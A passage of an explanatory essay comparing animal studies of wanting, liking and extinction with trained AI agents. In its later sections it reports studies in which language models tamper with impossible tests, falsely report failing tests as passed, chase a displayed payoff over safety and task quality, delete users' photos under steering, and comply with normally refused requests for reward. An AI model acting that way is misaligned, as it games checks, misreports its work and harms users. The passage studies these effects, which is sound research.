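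The result also shows that the rats remembered that the lever meant saltiness. If they had stored only a score for the lever, such as −1.25, a need for salt could not have changed their response to that lever in particular. In earlier experiments by other researchers, rats trained to perform an action for salt did not perform it more when salt-deficient until they had tasted salt in that state. Mike Robinson and Berridge suggest that the sudden change requires a distinctive cue, such as the lever, that can itself become attractive.

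Dopamine's role in the result is uncertain. The researchers found more activity in the dopamine system of rats that saw the lever while salt-deficient. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) presents an alternative to the κ formula that also fits the result, in which bodily state changes the value of salt without new learning.

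### The rod that gave shocks

A clearer case of wanting without liking comes from an experiment in which the outcome stayed unpleasant. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made neurons in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them through an optic fibre. The amygdala helps give rewards and threats their motivational importance. The rats explored a chamber with an electrified rod sticking out from one wall, and the laser switched on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

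Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as possible. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each one but usually returned within seconds or minutes, and most also nibbled or chewed the rod.

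When the researchers put up a barrier that hid the rod, the stimulated rats climbed over it about five times per session. They also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound they had previously heard near the rod, far more often than they did for a sound from their home cage. A simple failure to learn from the shocks would not explain either behavior. But Warlow and colleagues doubt that the rats wanted the shocks themselves. Sometimes a rat briefly held its paw back, as if to avoid a shock, before getting too close out of curiosity.

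The rats don't seem to have endured the shocks to get the laser. When the researchers let them switch it on by touching a harmless metal spout, only 4 of 19 rats from the shock experiment did so with any enthusiasm. The stimulation doesn't seem to have dulled the pain either, since the rats flinched at the shocks, and the same stimulation made rats freeze in fear for longer when a tone came before an unavoidable shock to the feet. The stimulation could therefore produce attraction or strengthen fear, depending on the situation.

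Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats. They found that activating only the neurons with D1 receptors, one type of dopamine receptor, was enough to produce the attraction. These rats averaged about 14 shocks a day over three days, compared with fewer than 2 for the controls. The average fell to about 2 on the fourth day, when the laser stayed off, and rose to between 11 and 12 when it was turned back on the next day.

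More than half of the stimulated rats in this study would work for the laser alone, so the laser's own appeal is a more serious alternative explanation than it was in 2020. However, rats that would not work for the laser were almost as attracted to the rod as those that would. Rats could also have received the laser without shocks by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

The researchers also tested an identical rod without electricity. Stimulated rats touched it no more often than controls did (18 to 20 times in a session, compared with about 26), and Nguyen and Berridge infer that the shocks contributed to the attraction. But the control rats' behavior suggests that rats touch a new object often unless it hurts them, so the stimulation may partly have stopped the shocks from deterring ordinary exploration. This simpler explanation wouldn't account for why the stimulated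 rats climbed a barrier to reach the electrified rod, or why they sought out sounds and smells associated with it.

### Why a lower value may leave the pull intact

Negative feedback can make an outcome less enjoyable, or it can lower the value an animal has learned to expect from it. These experiments show that neither change necessarily reduces how much the animal wants the outcome. The cocaine users favoured a button even though they reported no enjoyment from it, and the salt-deficient rats approached a lever that had only ever preceded something disgusting.

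In Zhang and colleagues' model, a penalty lowers the pull as long as κ stays the same. Suppose a series of bad outcomes cuts the sugar cue's V from 1.25 to 0.25. If κ then rises from 1 to 5, the first formula brings the pull back to 1.25, even though V is still 0.25. Under that formula, a large enough κ could restore the pull unless V is zero or less. Under the second, a large enough κ could overcome any negative V, though nothing suggests that real brains can raise κ without limit.

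The rats at the shock rod had learned from their punishment. Once the laser was off, they almost immediately began to avoid the rod. A test on that day alone would have suggested that the shocks had ended their attraction to it, but the attraction returned when the laser was on again the next day.

This doesn't mean punishment generally fails. One or two shocks were enough to keep the control rats away from the rod, and the salt lever repelled rats as long as their bodies had enough salt. The exceptions required an unusual state, which the researchers produced with a laser, hormones or drugs. How often such states arise outside the laboratory depends largely on whether incentive-sensitization theory is right about addiction.

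### Other explanations

Some researchers explain compulsive drug-taking as habit. In the oldest version of this view, a habit is an automatic response to a stimulus that takes over when a person's attention wanders. For example, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking even though he had just finished an apple. Modern versions usually call a behavior a habit if it persists after its outcome has lost its value.

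A habit can survive negative feedback without any wanting, so persistence alone doesn't distinguish habit from wanting. But habit can't explain the salt lever, because the rats' established response was to retreat from it. It also doesn't fit the climbing rats, which had never seen the barrier before. In human addiction, Terry Robinson and Berridge point out that people find money and dealers in ingenious ways, often in new circumstances. Habit may still explain part of what people do once they have the drug. Some habit theorists now add a motivational urge to their accounts, which brings them close to incentive-sensitization theory. Others compare the urge to a tic, which they think probably involves no motivation.

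Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, explains motivation and emotion with a single set of reward systems. Motivation is the state of working for an anticipated reward, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. If a person eats a food until full, its value falls and they stop working for it. Rolls treats habits separately because they continue after the reward has lost its value.

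This theory is simpler, and it fits most ordinary cases, in which animals pursue what they enjoy. It can also explain the salt lever, since salt deficiency made salt both attractive and pleasant. It less easily explains why some mice pursued sugar more without showing more liking for it. A defender could reply that facial expressions are a poor measure of pleasure. Rolls argues that automatic reactions such as freezing are a poor model of human emotion, and the same may be true of a rat's tongue protrusions.

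In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) accepts that liking and wanting differ and asks why an animal would need both. Survival depends on how nutritious food is, but digestion takes so long that the animal can't easily tell which of its actions led to a good meal. Liking is an early guess, based on taste, at how nutritious the food is. It lets the animal learn immediately, while wanting eventually follows the food's real value.

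Dayan expresses this with potential-based shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that adds a provisional reward when the animal reaches a promising state and takes it away later. In one of his simulated examples, a very sweet food with no nutritional value earns a provisional reward of 2 when the animal tastes it. Because this reward is later withdrawn, the sweetness speeds up early learning but adds nothing to the long-run total, so it doesn't permanently distort the food's value.

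On this account too, making an outcome less enjoyable need not make it less wanted, because enjoyment is only a first estimate of the outcome's worth. But if its real worth falls, wanting should eventually fall too. Experiments that deliver food directly to the stomach support this for eating, since signals from the gut seem to affect how much animals eat in the long run more than taste does. Addiction is harder to explain this way, because drugs still attract people long after they have proved harmful.

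Researchers also dispute whether the theory applies to opioids. Most of the original evidence came from cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on the dopamine system. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2026) respond to several critics in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* Aldo Badiani and colleagues argue that dopamine is crucial for taking stimulants but not for taking opioids. They also found that people and rats prefer heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere. David Nutt and colleagues cite brain scans in which 50 milligrams of heroin produced euphoria in addicted people without measurable dopamine release.

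A high without dopamine supports the claim that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, but it is a problem for the claim that sensitized dopamine release makes people want heroin. Terry Robinson and Berridge reply that the participants in those scans had used heroin for about ten years and had taken methadone, another opioid, only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance may have hidden any sensitization. Two other studies found dopamine release, one after morphine and one after the synthetic opioid remifentanil. The morphine study found a change of 8% to 9% in the scan signal, but the method is so insensitive that this could correspond to a roughly fivefold increase in dopamine.

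They concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory, and that no study has shown that heroin itself increases dopamine in people. They rely more on animal studies and on scans in which opioid cues activate reward regions in users' brains. If the critics are right, opioids will need a different chemical explanation, but the people who worked for morphine they believed was a placebo would still have pursued a drug without reporting pleasure from it.

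## What could count as wanting in a trained agent

A rat can pursue something it does not enjoy because the brain system that drives pursuit is partly separate from the one that produces enjoyment. Developers do not design such a system into a language model. After release, the model usually gets no reward, since its weights are fixed and nobody scores its answers to change them. If it still cheats on tests, the cause must be in its weights or in the text it is working from.

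The cause may just be a stored record of which actions to take, either as a value for each action or as the probabilities in a policy. The agent may instead estimate how good various outcomes are and plan how to reach the best one. Or its network may have learned a goal that it can apply to new situations. These agents can behave identically until an outcome they used to pursue turns bad, and psychologists have a test for that case.

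### Spoiling the reward away from the lever

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and used injections to make some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones. When they put the lever back, the rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

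No food arrived during this final test, so the pellets' disgusting taste could not discourage pressing directly. The rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces these pellets, and that these pellets are now bad. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, lists both kinds of knowledge as requirements for goal-directed action, and adds that habit takes over as an action becomes familiar. Adams found a similar shift in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed more slowly after the food was spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

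An artificial agent with stored action values behaves like the second group. Suppose it always takes the action with the highest value, and that pressing has a value Q of 1 while doing anything else has a steady value of 0.2. After each press, the agent updates Q:

new Q = Q + 0.1 × (r − Q)

where r is the reward it just received. The trainers now feed it pellets away from the lever, with a reward of −1 for each. This teaches the agent that eating pellets is bad, but the formula changes the value of pressing only when the agent presses. Back at the lever, it presses as if nothing had happened. With no food in the test, r is 0 and each press removes a tenth of Q, so the agent presses 16 times before Q falls below 0.2. An agent whose pellets were never spoiled would also press 16 times. If the spoiled pellets did come out, five presses would be enough to stop it.

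A planning agent stores the probability that pressing produces a pellet (90%) separately from the pellet's value (1). It multiplies the two, gets 0.9 for pressing, and presses. When the pellet's value changes to −1, the same calculation gives −0.9, and the agent doesn't press again.

Real planners are less reliable than this. They can't look ahead forever, so they usually stop after a number of steps and use a stored estimate of how good the position they've reached is, which may be out of date. If the planner's search ends at the food tray and its estimate for the tray dates from when the pellets were good, it will keep pressing.

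A policy network stores probabilities instead of values, but as with the first agent, penalties received elsewhere need not change what it does at the lever. They might still change it, because the same weights handle every situation and training in one can affect behavior in another. A large network may also do something like planning internally. Some of its weights could compute what the grader rewards while others use the result to choose an action, which would make it an agent with a learned goal. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) treats an internalized version of the training reward as a precursor that exists before any hacking is visible.

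The promise test with o3 is a partial check on this, since a habit of breaking promises would have persisted when the model's beliefs about its grader changed. But the researchers changed only which action earned approval, which is like moving the rat's pellets to a different lever without spoiling them. The equivalent of spoiling them would be to convince the model that the grader's approval no longer counts for anything, then see whether it still tries to please the grader.

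### The actor and the critic

Some reinforcement learning systems keep the choice of actions and the estimate of value in separate parts. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates V(s), the total future reward the agent can expect from situation s. After each step, the system compares what happened with what the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the new situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than expected, so the system raises both V(s) and the probability of the action. If δ is negative, it lowers both.

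Campero describes a proposal, based on a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, that the critic resembles liking and the actor resembles wanting. The critic estimates how good something is, and the actor determines whether the agent pursues it. Because the two are stored separately, one can change without the other. If the critic's estimate of a drug falls while the agent is away from it, the actor's tendency to take the drug stays the same until the agent takes it again and δ is negative.

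This neatly explains how pursuit can outlast value, but it fits the animal experiments badly. An actor changes only through updates, while salt-deficient rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it in that state. An actor never trained in that state would have no particular reason to do so, which makes it look more like a store of habits than like incentive salience. The critic is also an odd match for liking, since it predicts future reward, while a rat licking its lips is reacting to sugar already on its tongue. Dayan's account, which Campero mentions as an alternative, treats liking as a provisional reward, so liking would belong in r, not V.

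The comparison gets even weaker once training ends. Developers who used a critic normally leave it out of the released system, and GRPO never has one because it uses the group's average score instead. A frozen policy receives no r, and nothing calculates δ. It can keep cheating indefinitely with nothing in it that corresponds to pleasure. Calling the actor's tendencies "wanting" would explain nothing, because every trained policy, including the boat that circled for points, would then want whatever it does.

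However, a network may contain something like a critic even if nobody built one. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models to move through a text maze in which one meaningless emoji brought reward and another brought a penalty. They then averaged the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, over runs that ended at the penalized emoji, and subtracted the average over other runs. The result was a *direction*, a pattern that they could look for elsewhere or add to the network, which is called *steering*.

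The penalty direction also showed up when the models failed at unrelated tasks, such as maths problems. Steering with it made them backtrack, refuse more requests and report less confidence in their answers. It had these effects even in copies never trained on the maze, so the training seems to have linked the emoji to an existing representation of how well things are going. A frozen model could therefore represent how well it is doing without receiving any reward.

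Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews this and similar studies and argues that the states they found may be preferences, judgements about value, or beliefs about what a character feels, rather than anything like pleasure. A person can know they got exactly what they wanted and feel nothing, and a representation of success could be like that knowledge.

### An agent that watches its own payoff

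Most of these agents never see their reward. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models that did, using MoneyWorld, an artificial set of tasks in which a dashboard displays the agent's payoff. In kinds of work they had not trained on, these models neglected the real task to pursue the displayed payoff, while models trained without the display stayed honest. When the researchers rewrote the display, the models trained with it followed the new version.

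*Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard* (2026), a podcast episode about the paper, gives more detail, but its script is AI-written, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Each task is a workplace decision with a menu of actions. Every action has a payoff, which training rewards, and a true quality, which the researchers measure but never reward. In a first version of MoneyWorld, the wording of the actions revealed which one paid. All the models learned to chase money, regardless of whether the display was visible, hidden or random.

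In the second version, the highest-reward action changed from one episode to the next, and only the display showed which one it was. Choosing that action earned a reward of about 14, the honest action earned about 4, and guessing among the dishonest ones earned less than 3 on average. Cheating was therefore better than honesty, on average, only if the model read the display. Models trained this way took the displayed action in 97% to 100% of cases in new domains. When the researchers hid the display, the rate fell to about 10%.

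Those rates come from a training method that scored every available action, including the ones the model didn't choose. With ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns only from the actions it takes, the rate in new domains was about 77% to 83%. The decisions were also single multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the work of an agent running for hours.

Che and Wu report that the habit could also override a model's safety training. The models had trained only on harmless tasks involving money, and they always took the safe action when there was no dashboard. They switched to an unsafe action when the dashboard rewarded it, then returned to the safe one when the dashboard was removed. In one of the podcast's examples, a model that used to send a healthcare case for review marked it as low priority to clear the queue.

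Che and Wu call the models "addicted". Their behaviour somewhat resembles addiction in that a cue sets it off, it overrides things the model otherwise does reliably, and a period without the cue doesn't remove it. According to the podcast, unsafe choices returned to 100% as soon as the display came back.

But following the display earned the models the most reward, while people with an addiction keep taking a drug even though it does them great harm. In MoneyWorld, following the display made the models' work worse, but the quality of the work had never been part of their reward. We wouldn't call a salesperson addicted for recommending whatever earns the biggest commission, and the models were behaving the same way.

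Rewriting the display doesn't settle the question, because it changes only which action earns the payoff. Adams and Dickinson's experiment is still missing. Researchers could tell a trained model that the dashboard is broken, or that its payoffs have been cancelled, and see whether it still takes the displayed action. If it stopped, it would be pursuing the payoff much as the planner pursues pellets. If it carried on, it would have either a habit of matching the display or something closer to a craving. Until that test is done, calling the model "addicted" goes beyond the results. They show that a model can learn to depend on a visible payoff, and that it does so when the display provides information it needs.

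### States that change behaviour without new learning

Hunger makes a rat press a lever more without teaching it anything about the lever. A language model's activations change during a task while its weights stay the same, so some of them might work similarly. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that such states matter for safety because they affect what models do, regardless of their moral status.

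In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a state that precedes cheating. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, that were going either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They used the difference in average activations between the two sets as a "going badly" direction, which they call task badness.

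They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It hardly rose in runs without cheating. By the end of the cheating runs it had dropped to 0.8%, but it stayed at 5.6% in the honest runs, which kept failing. At some point, 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which others cheated, so reaching that level did not make cheating inevitable.

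Steering shows that the state helps cause the cheating. On one task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut this to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating entirely, but for a bad reason, since in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. On a second task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

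The direction may simply track how the task is going, which would explain the drop after a hack, when the tests pass. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe the drop as relief, but this explanation is simpler. The steering doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so the state probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated, although subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. The study didn't include wellbeing ratings from the models, so it can't show whether their choices ever differed from their reported feelings.

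Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, come closer to testing this. They extracted a "pain" direction by contrasting sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation and similar experiences with sentences about fear, anger and other unpleasant but not painful experiences. They found one in all 25 open models they examined. When they steered the models with it, neutral prompts about putting receipts in a drawer or filling out a form led to statements of worthlessness and failure.

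If the direction worked like pain, a steered model should try to stop the steering. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 models some extra training so they wouldn't answer that an AI has no feelings, then let them choose between two buttons whose effects were described. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model's first choice was the button named first in each row.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
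|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve its pain, or do nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |

Steering made the model less likely to choose free relief and much more likely to choose destruction. The model also chose to delete the photos less often when it was promised pain relief for doing so (55% of cases) than when it was promised nothing (75%).

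The direction that made models express distress did not make them seek an end to it. This is the clearest split between expression and choice in these studies, but at most it shows distress without a desire for relief, rather than wanting without liking. It may not show even that. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, so its choices may not reflect preferences at all. The model wasn't simply confused, since it still answered 99.6% of easy two-option questions correctly. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the avoidance of harm, which is worrying whether or not it has anything to do with pain.

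The third study, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, measured choice and reported wellbeing directly. It showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" It also had the models rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after single conversations. Williams reports that the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47 across 42 models, which means that one measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from the coarse rating scale. The two measures are also less independent than they seem, because asking a model which experience made it happier is also asking it to report its wellbeing.

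The team also made "euphorics", texts and images optimized so that models prefer them in forced choices. The Center for AI Safety notes that euphorics also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and the positivity of their answers, though they weren't optimized for either. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) describes an experiment in which models chose repeatedly among several options and came to mostly pick the one that delivered a euphoric. When the researchers promised more euphorics to models that had already been exposed to them, those models were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

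This sounds more like addiction than anything in MoneyWorld does, but the models also rated what they chose highly. The cocaine users who pressed a button for a dose they couldn't feel are a more telling comparison, because they kept choosing the drug even though they reported no effect that would explain the choice. In a similar experiment with euphorics, researchers would weaken the image step by step until a model rated it no better than an ordinary picture, then check whether the model still picked it.

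## Extinction and resurgence: how a lost behaviour comes back

An agent that stores a value for each action gives up on a lever once enough presses have earned nothing. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a similar rule for animals that learn about a cue, such as a tone that comes before food. After each trial, the value V of the cue changes by

ΔV = α(λ − V)

where λ is the reward that arrived and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the tone has a value of 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and the food stops coming. Each unrewarded trial then removes a fifth of whatever value is left, so V falls to 0.8, then to 0.64, and after ten trials to about 0.11. Psychologists call this procedure extinction, and they use the same word for the decline in responding.

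After a few dozen such trials, V would be practically zero and the rule would predict the same behaviour from this animal as from one that had never heard the tone, so extinction would be unlearning. The paper *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction the rule's main weakness, because researchers now widely agree that it is wrong. Extinguished responses come back in circumstances that teach the animal nothing new about the cue.

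### Responses that return after extinction

Ivan Pavlov found one such case in his dogs. He showed a dog meat powder, out of its reach, every three minutes, and by the fifth and sixth presentations the dog had stopped salivating. When he showed it the powder a seventh time, after a two-hour break, some of the salivation returned. Macmillan's *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation* shows this effect, called spontaneous recovery, using Pavlov's 1927 data. The dog had learned nothing more about the meat during the break, so the value that seemed lost must have survived.

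Even a small distraction could interrupt the decline in salivation. In a lecture reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, Pavlov pointed to a demonstration in which saliva rose from 5 drops to 7 at the fifth presentation, just as a small disturbance occurred. He thought the disturbance had weakened the extinction rather than the reflex.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. In *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, rats learned to avoid a shock by running across a box when they got a warning signal. After extinction, they faced the signal again in the context where extinction had happened and in a different one. They ran 3.2 times on average in the extinction context and 4.3 times in the other. The effect was about as strong whether the other context was the one used in the original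 training or one new to the rats.

In other experiments, the original context mattered more. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* describes 12 rats whose training and extinction took place in the same context. When the rats were moved to a different context, they checked for their drink less than before, so leaving the place of extinction was not enough to bring the response back. Returning to the training context is the more dependable trigger. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026), it briefly restored both the number of lever presses and the way rats had spread them over a row of levers.

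An animal can also start responding again after it experiences the outcome without the cue, which is called reinstatement. For example, if a rat learned to fear a tone that came before shocks and then lost that fear through extinction, a few shocks without the tone can make it fear the tone again. Reinstatement is stronger when the extra shocks happen in the place where the rat will be tested, according to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*.

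The most direct test of erasure is to reward the cue again and see how fast the animal relearns. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, trained mice with two tones, each followed by sugar water half the time, and measured how much the mice licked in anticipation. They then played the tones without sugar until the licking stopped. When the sugar returned, these mice licked in response to the tone again within a few trials, much sooner than when they first learned.

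These effects may have different causes, rather than all coming from one surviving memory. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of fear in ageing mice, cites experiments in which damage to the hippocampus abolished renewal but not reinstatement. Damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, abolished reinstatement but not renewal.

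### A second meaning for the same cue

Mark Bouton, in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), argues that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old in place. After extinction, a cue has two meanings, "food is coming" and "no food is coming", and the context determines which one the animal acts on. Bouton compares the cue to the word "Fire!", which gets one reaction in a movie theatre and another in a shooting gallery. He applies this to actions too, so a lever can be as ambiguous as a tone.

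*Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, Bouton's 2004 review, concludes that what an animal learns in extinction depends especially on context. This is why renewal mostly works against extinction. What the animal learned first carries over to new places, but much of what it learned in extinction does not. Spontaneous recovery also fits this account if the passage of time counts as a change of context, but "context" then covers so much that it is hard to say what would refute it.

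The full Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce renewal, though its critics sometimes treat it as a rule that only erases learning. Its error is the difference between the reward and the combined value of all the cues present, including the room, and each cue takes a share of the correction. Suppose the tone starts at 1 and the room at 0, and each has a learning rate of 0.1. The combined value falls by a fifth on each unrewarded trial and reaches 0.11 after ten, as before. By then the tone has fallen only to 0.55, while the room has dropped to −0.45. If the rat now hears the tone in a neutral room, its expectation rises from 0.11 to 0.55, because the first room's negative value no longer offsets the tone's.

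*Explaining the Return of Fear* extends the idea to spontaneous recovery by letting the room's negative value fade with time. It predicts that a rat will show less spontaneous recovery if the test is held outside the extinction room. As far as the paper reports, no experiment had tested this. The weak point is the negative value itself, because Bouton and his colleagues found little sign of it when they looked for it in extinction rooms in the 1980s. That is part of the reason he thinks the context selects a meaning instead of having a value of its own.

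### Inferring a new situation

Bouton's account doesn't specify when an animal will store a new meaning instead of revising the old one. David Redish and colleagues offered an answer in 2007 with a two-part model. One part learns values by correcting errors, much as Rescorla and Wagner proposed. The other, as *Nonhuman gamblers* explains, sorts experience into situations and creates a new situation when rewards that used to be plentiful stop coming. The values of the old situation then stop changing, because the animal no longer thinks it is in that situation.

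The model may also explain some problem gambling. A gambler who has had a huge win strongly expects to win again. The gambler treats later losses as belonging to a different situation, perhaps a bad machine or an unlucky night, so they don't weaken that expectation. *Nonhuman gamblers* cautions that there are empirical doubts about whether an early big win has this effect.

Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv gave the same idea a probabilistic form in 2010. In their model, an animal assumes that hidden situations, or latent causes, produce what it observes. On each trial it asks whether an old situation or a new one better explains what just happened. An old situation is more plausible beforehand the more trials the animal has already assigned to it. After N trials, the starting probabilities are

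P(old situation) = n / (N + g)

P(new situation) = g / (N + g)

where n is the number of trials assigned to the old situation and g sets how readily the animal supposes that something new is going on.

If a rat has had 50 rewarded trials, all in one situation, and g is 1, the starting probabilities are 50/51 for the old situation and 1/51 for a new one. Suppose the next trial is unrewarded. The model adds one imaginary rewarded trial and one imaginary unrewarded trial to each situation's record, so that no outcome is ever impossible. It therefore gives an unrewarded trial a chance of 1 in 52 in the old situation, which has never produced one, and 1 in 2 in a new situation. Combining these chances with the starting probabilities, the rat should put the probability of a new situation at 34%. If the room has also changed, and the model treats the room in the same way, the probability rises to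 93%.

When the room changes, the rat assigns the unrewarded trials to a new situation and hardly revises what it knows about the old one. When it goes back to the first room, the old situation again best explains what it observes, and the response returns. In the model from *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, the room has no value and affects only the animal's belief about which situation it is in.

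### Rewards that come only sometimes

Rats and pigeons usually keep responding longer in extinction if they were previously rewarded only some of the time rather than every time. The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the reverse. At a learning rate of 0.2, the value of a tone that was always followed by food starts at 1 and takes 11 unrewarded trials to fall below 0.1, while the value of a tone that was followed by food half the time starts at about 0.5 and takes only 8.

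Part of the explanation is that an animal can't respond to a change it hasn't detected. If food always followed the tone, the first miss is evidence of a change. If food followed half the time, three misses in a row happen by chance one time in eight, and the animal needs about ten before chance becomes a poor explanation (1 in 1,024). Animals that were rewarded only occasionally have also learned to keep going after a disappointment, so extinction feels to them much like training. Bouton's 2004 review discusses both of these among four possible causes of extinction. The other two are that the animal learns to inhibit the response and that the missing reward violates an expectation.

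Under the model of hidden situations, if 25 of the rat's 50 trials had gone unrewarded, another unrewarded trial would be ordinary for the old situation, and the probability of a new one would be just 2%. The rat would therefore attribute the trial to the old situation and revise the old memory a little. Slow extinction would thus change what the animal originally learned, while sudden extinction would leave it intact.

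Gershman and colleagues tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), using rats that had learned to fear a tone paired with shocks. During extinction, the shocks stopped at once for some rats and became gradually rarer for others. A control group got occasional shocks that became more frequent. Fear came back in the control group and in the rats whose shocks stopped at once, both after a delay and after new shocks without the tone. Gradual extinction prevented both kinds of return. Because fear came back in the control group, the occasional shocks alone can't explain this result.

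This is fairly good evidence that the way a reward or punishment ends affects what remains afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the old memory changed. Jeong and colleagues point out that a gradual decline may just teach the animal to expect few shocks in general. It could then show little fear even if it still associated the tone with shock.

### Rewards that arrive without their cue

The mice in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues relearned within a few trials, but a second group did not. The only difference in treatment was that, while tone A played without sugar, the second group also heard tone B, which still brought sugar half the time. The researchers extinguished the response to tone B only later. When both tones brought sugar again, these mice relearned tone B rapidly but took about as long to relearn tone A as they had taken to learn it the first time. Four in ten never started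 licking to tone A again, while every mouse in the first group did.

This meets the strictest standard for removal, which is that relearning should be no faster than learning from scratch. But negative feedback alone did not produce this result. Both groups heard tone A without getting a reward until they stopped licking, but the second group also kept getting sugar without hearing tone A first.

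Jeong and colleagues predicted this from a model in which animals learn by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks what came before it and updates P(cue ← reward), the share of rewards that the cue preceded. To decide what to expect from the cue, it then calculates

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone brings sugar half the time and sugar never comes without the tone. The backward probability, that a tone preceded a given reward, is then 1. There is one reward for every two tones, so the animal expects sugar after a tone with a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. In ordinary extinction the rewards stop, so P(reward) and the expectation both fall to zero. But the backward probability stays at 1, because it is only updated when a reward arrives. Once sugar is as common as before, the expectation is 0.5 again. If the animal had meanwhile received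 enough sugar without the tone to lower the backward probability to 0.1, the expectation would rise to only 0.05.

The researchers used a third group of mice to compare the backward-looking model with the hidden-situation models. Like the ordinary group, these mice first had five daily sessions of tone A without sugar. They then had sessions of tone B with sugar, without tone A. Afterwards they were slow to relearn tone A, as the backward-looking model predicts. If the memory of tone A had already been stored under an old situation and protected there, the tone B sessions should not have affected it. In another experiment, the researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons for five seconds after each sugar delivery on tone B trials. These mice still relearned tone A quickly, which suggests that the erasure requires the dopamine response to the reward.

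The formula also accounts for reinstatement, an apparent counterexample in which the outcome comes without its cue and the response returns instead of disappearing. A few shocks without the tone quickly raise the expected rate of shocks but barely lower the share of past shocks that followed the tone, so the fear comes back. Only a long series of such shocks would break the link between the tone and shock.

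Slow relearning might also come from new learning. A naive mouse learns to lick for tone A, so a mouse whose old memory had been erased should learn to as well. The 40% that never relearned may have learned a reason to ignore the tone, and Jeong and colleagues agree that their model doesn't strictly predict this result. They also note that a similar experiment with pigeons had a different result, but they found the same slowing with alcohol as the reward and with shocks in place of rewards. They report that people who received cocaine in a treatment setting later said they used less of it, but describe these data as preliminary and call for controlled trials.

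### Resurgence

In daily life, people who stop rewarding a bad habit usually also reward a better one. A therapist treating a child who hits people to get attention will teach the child to ask for it, and make sure that asking works. The hitting stops, often quickly. *Resurgence* is the return of the hitting when asking becomes less effective.

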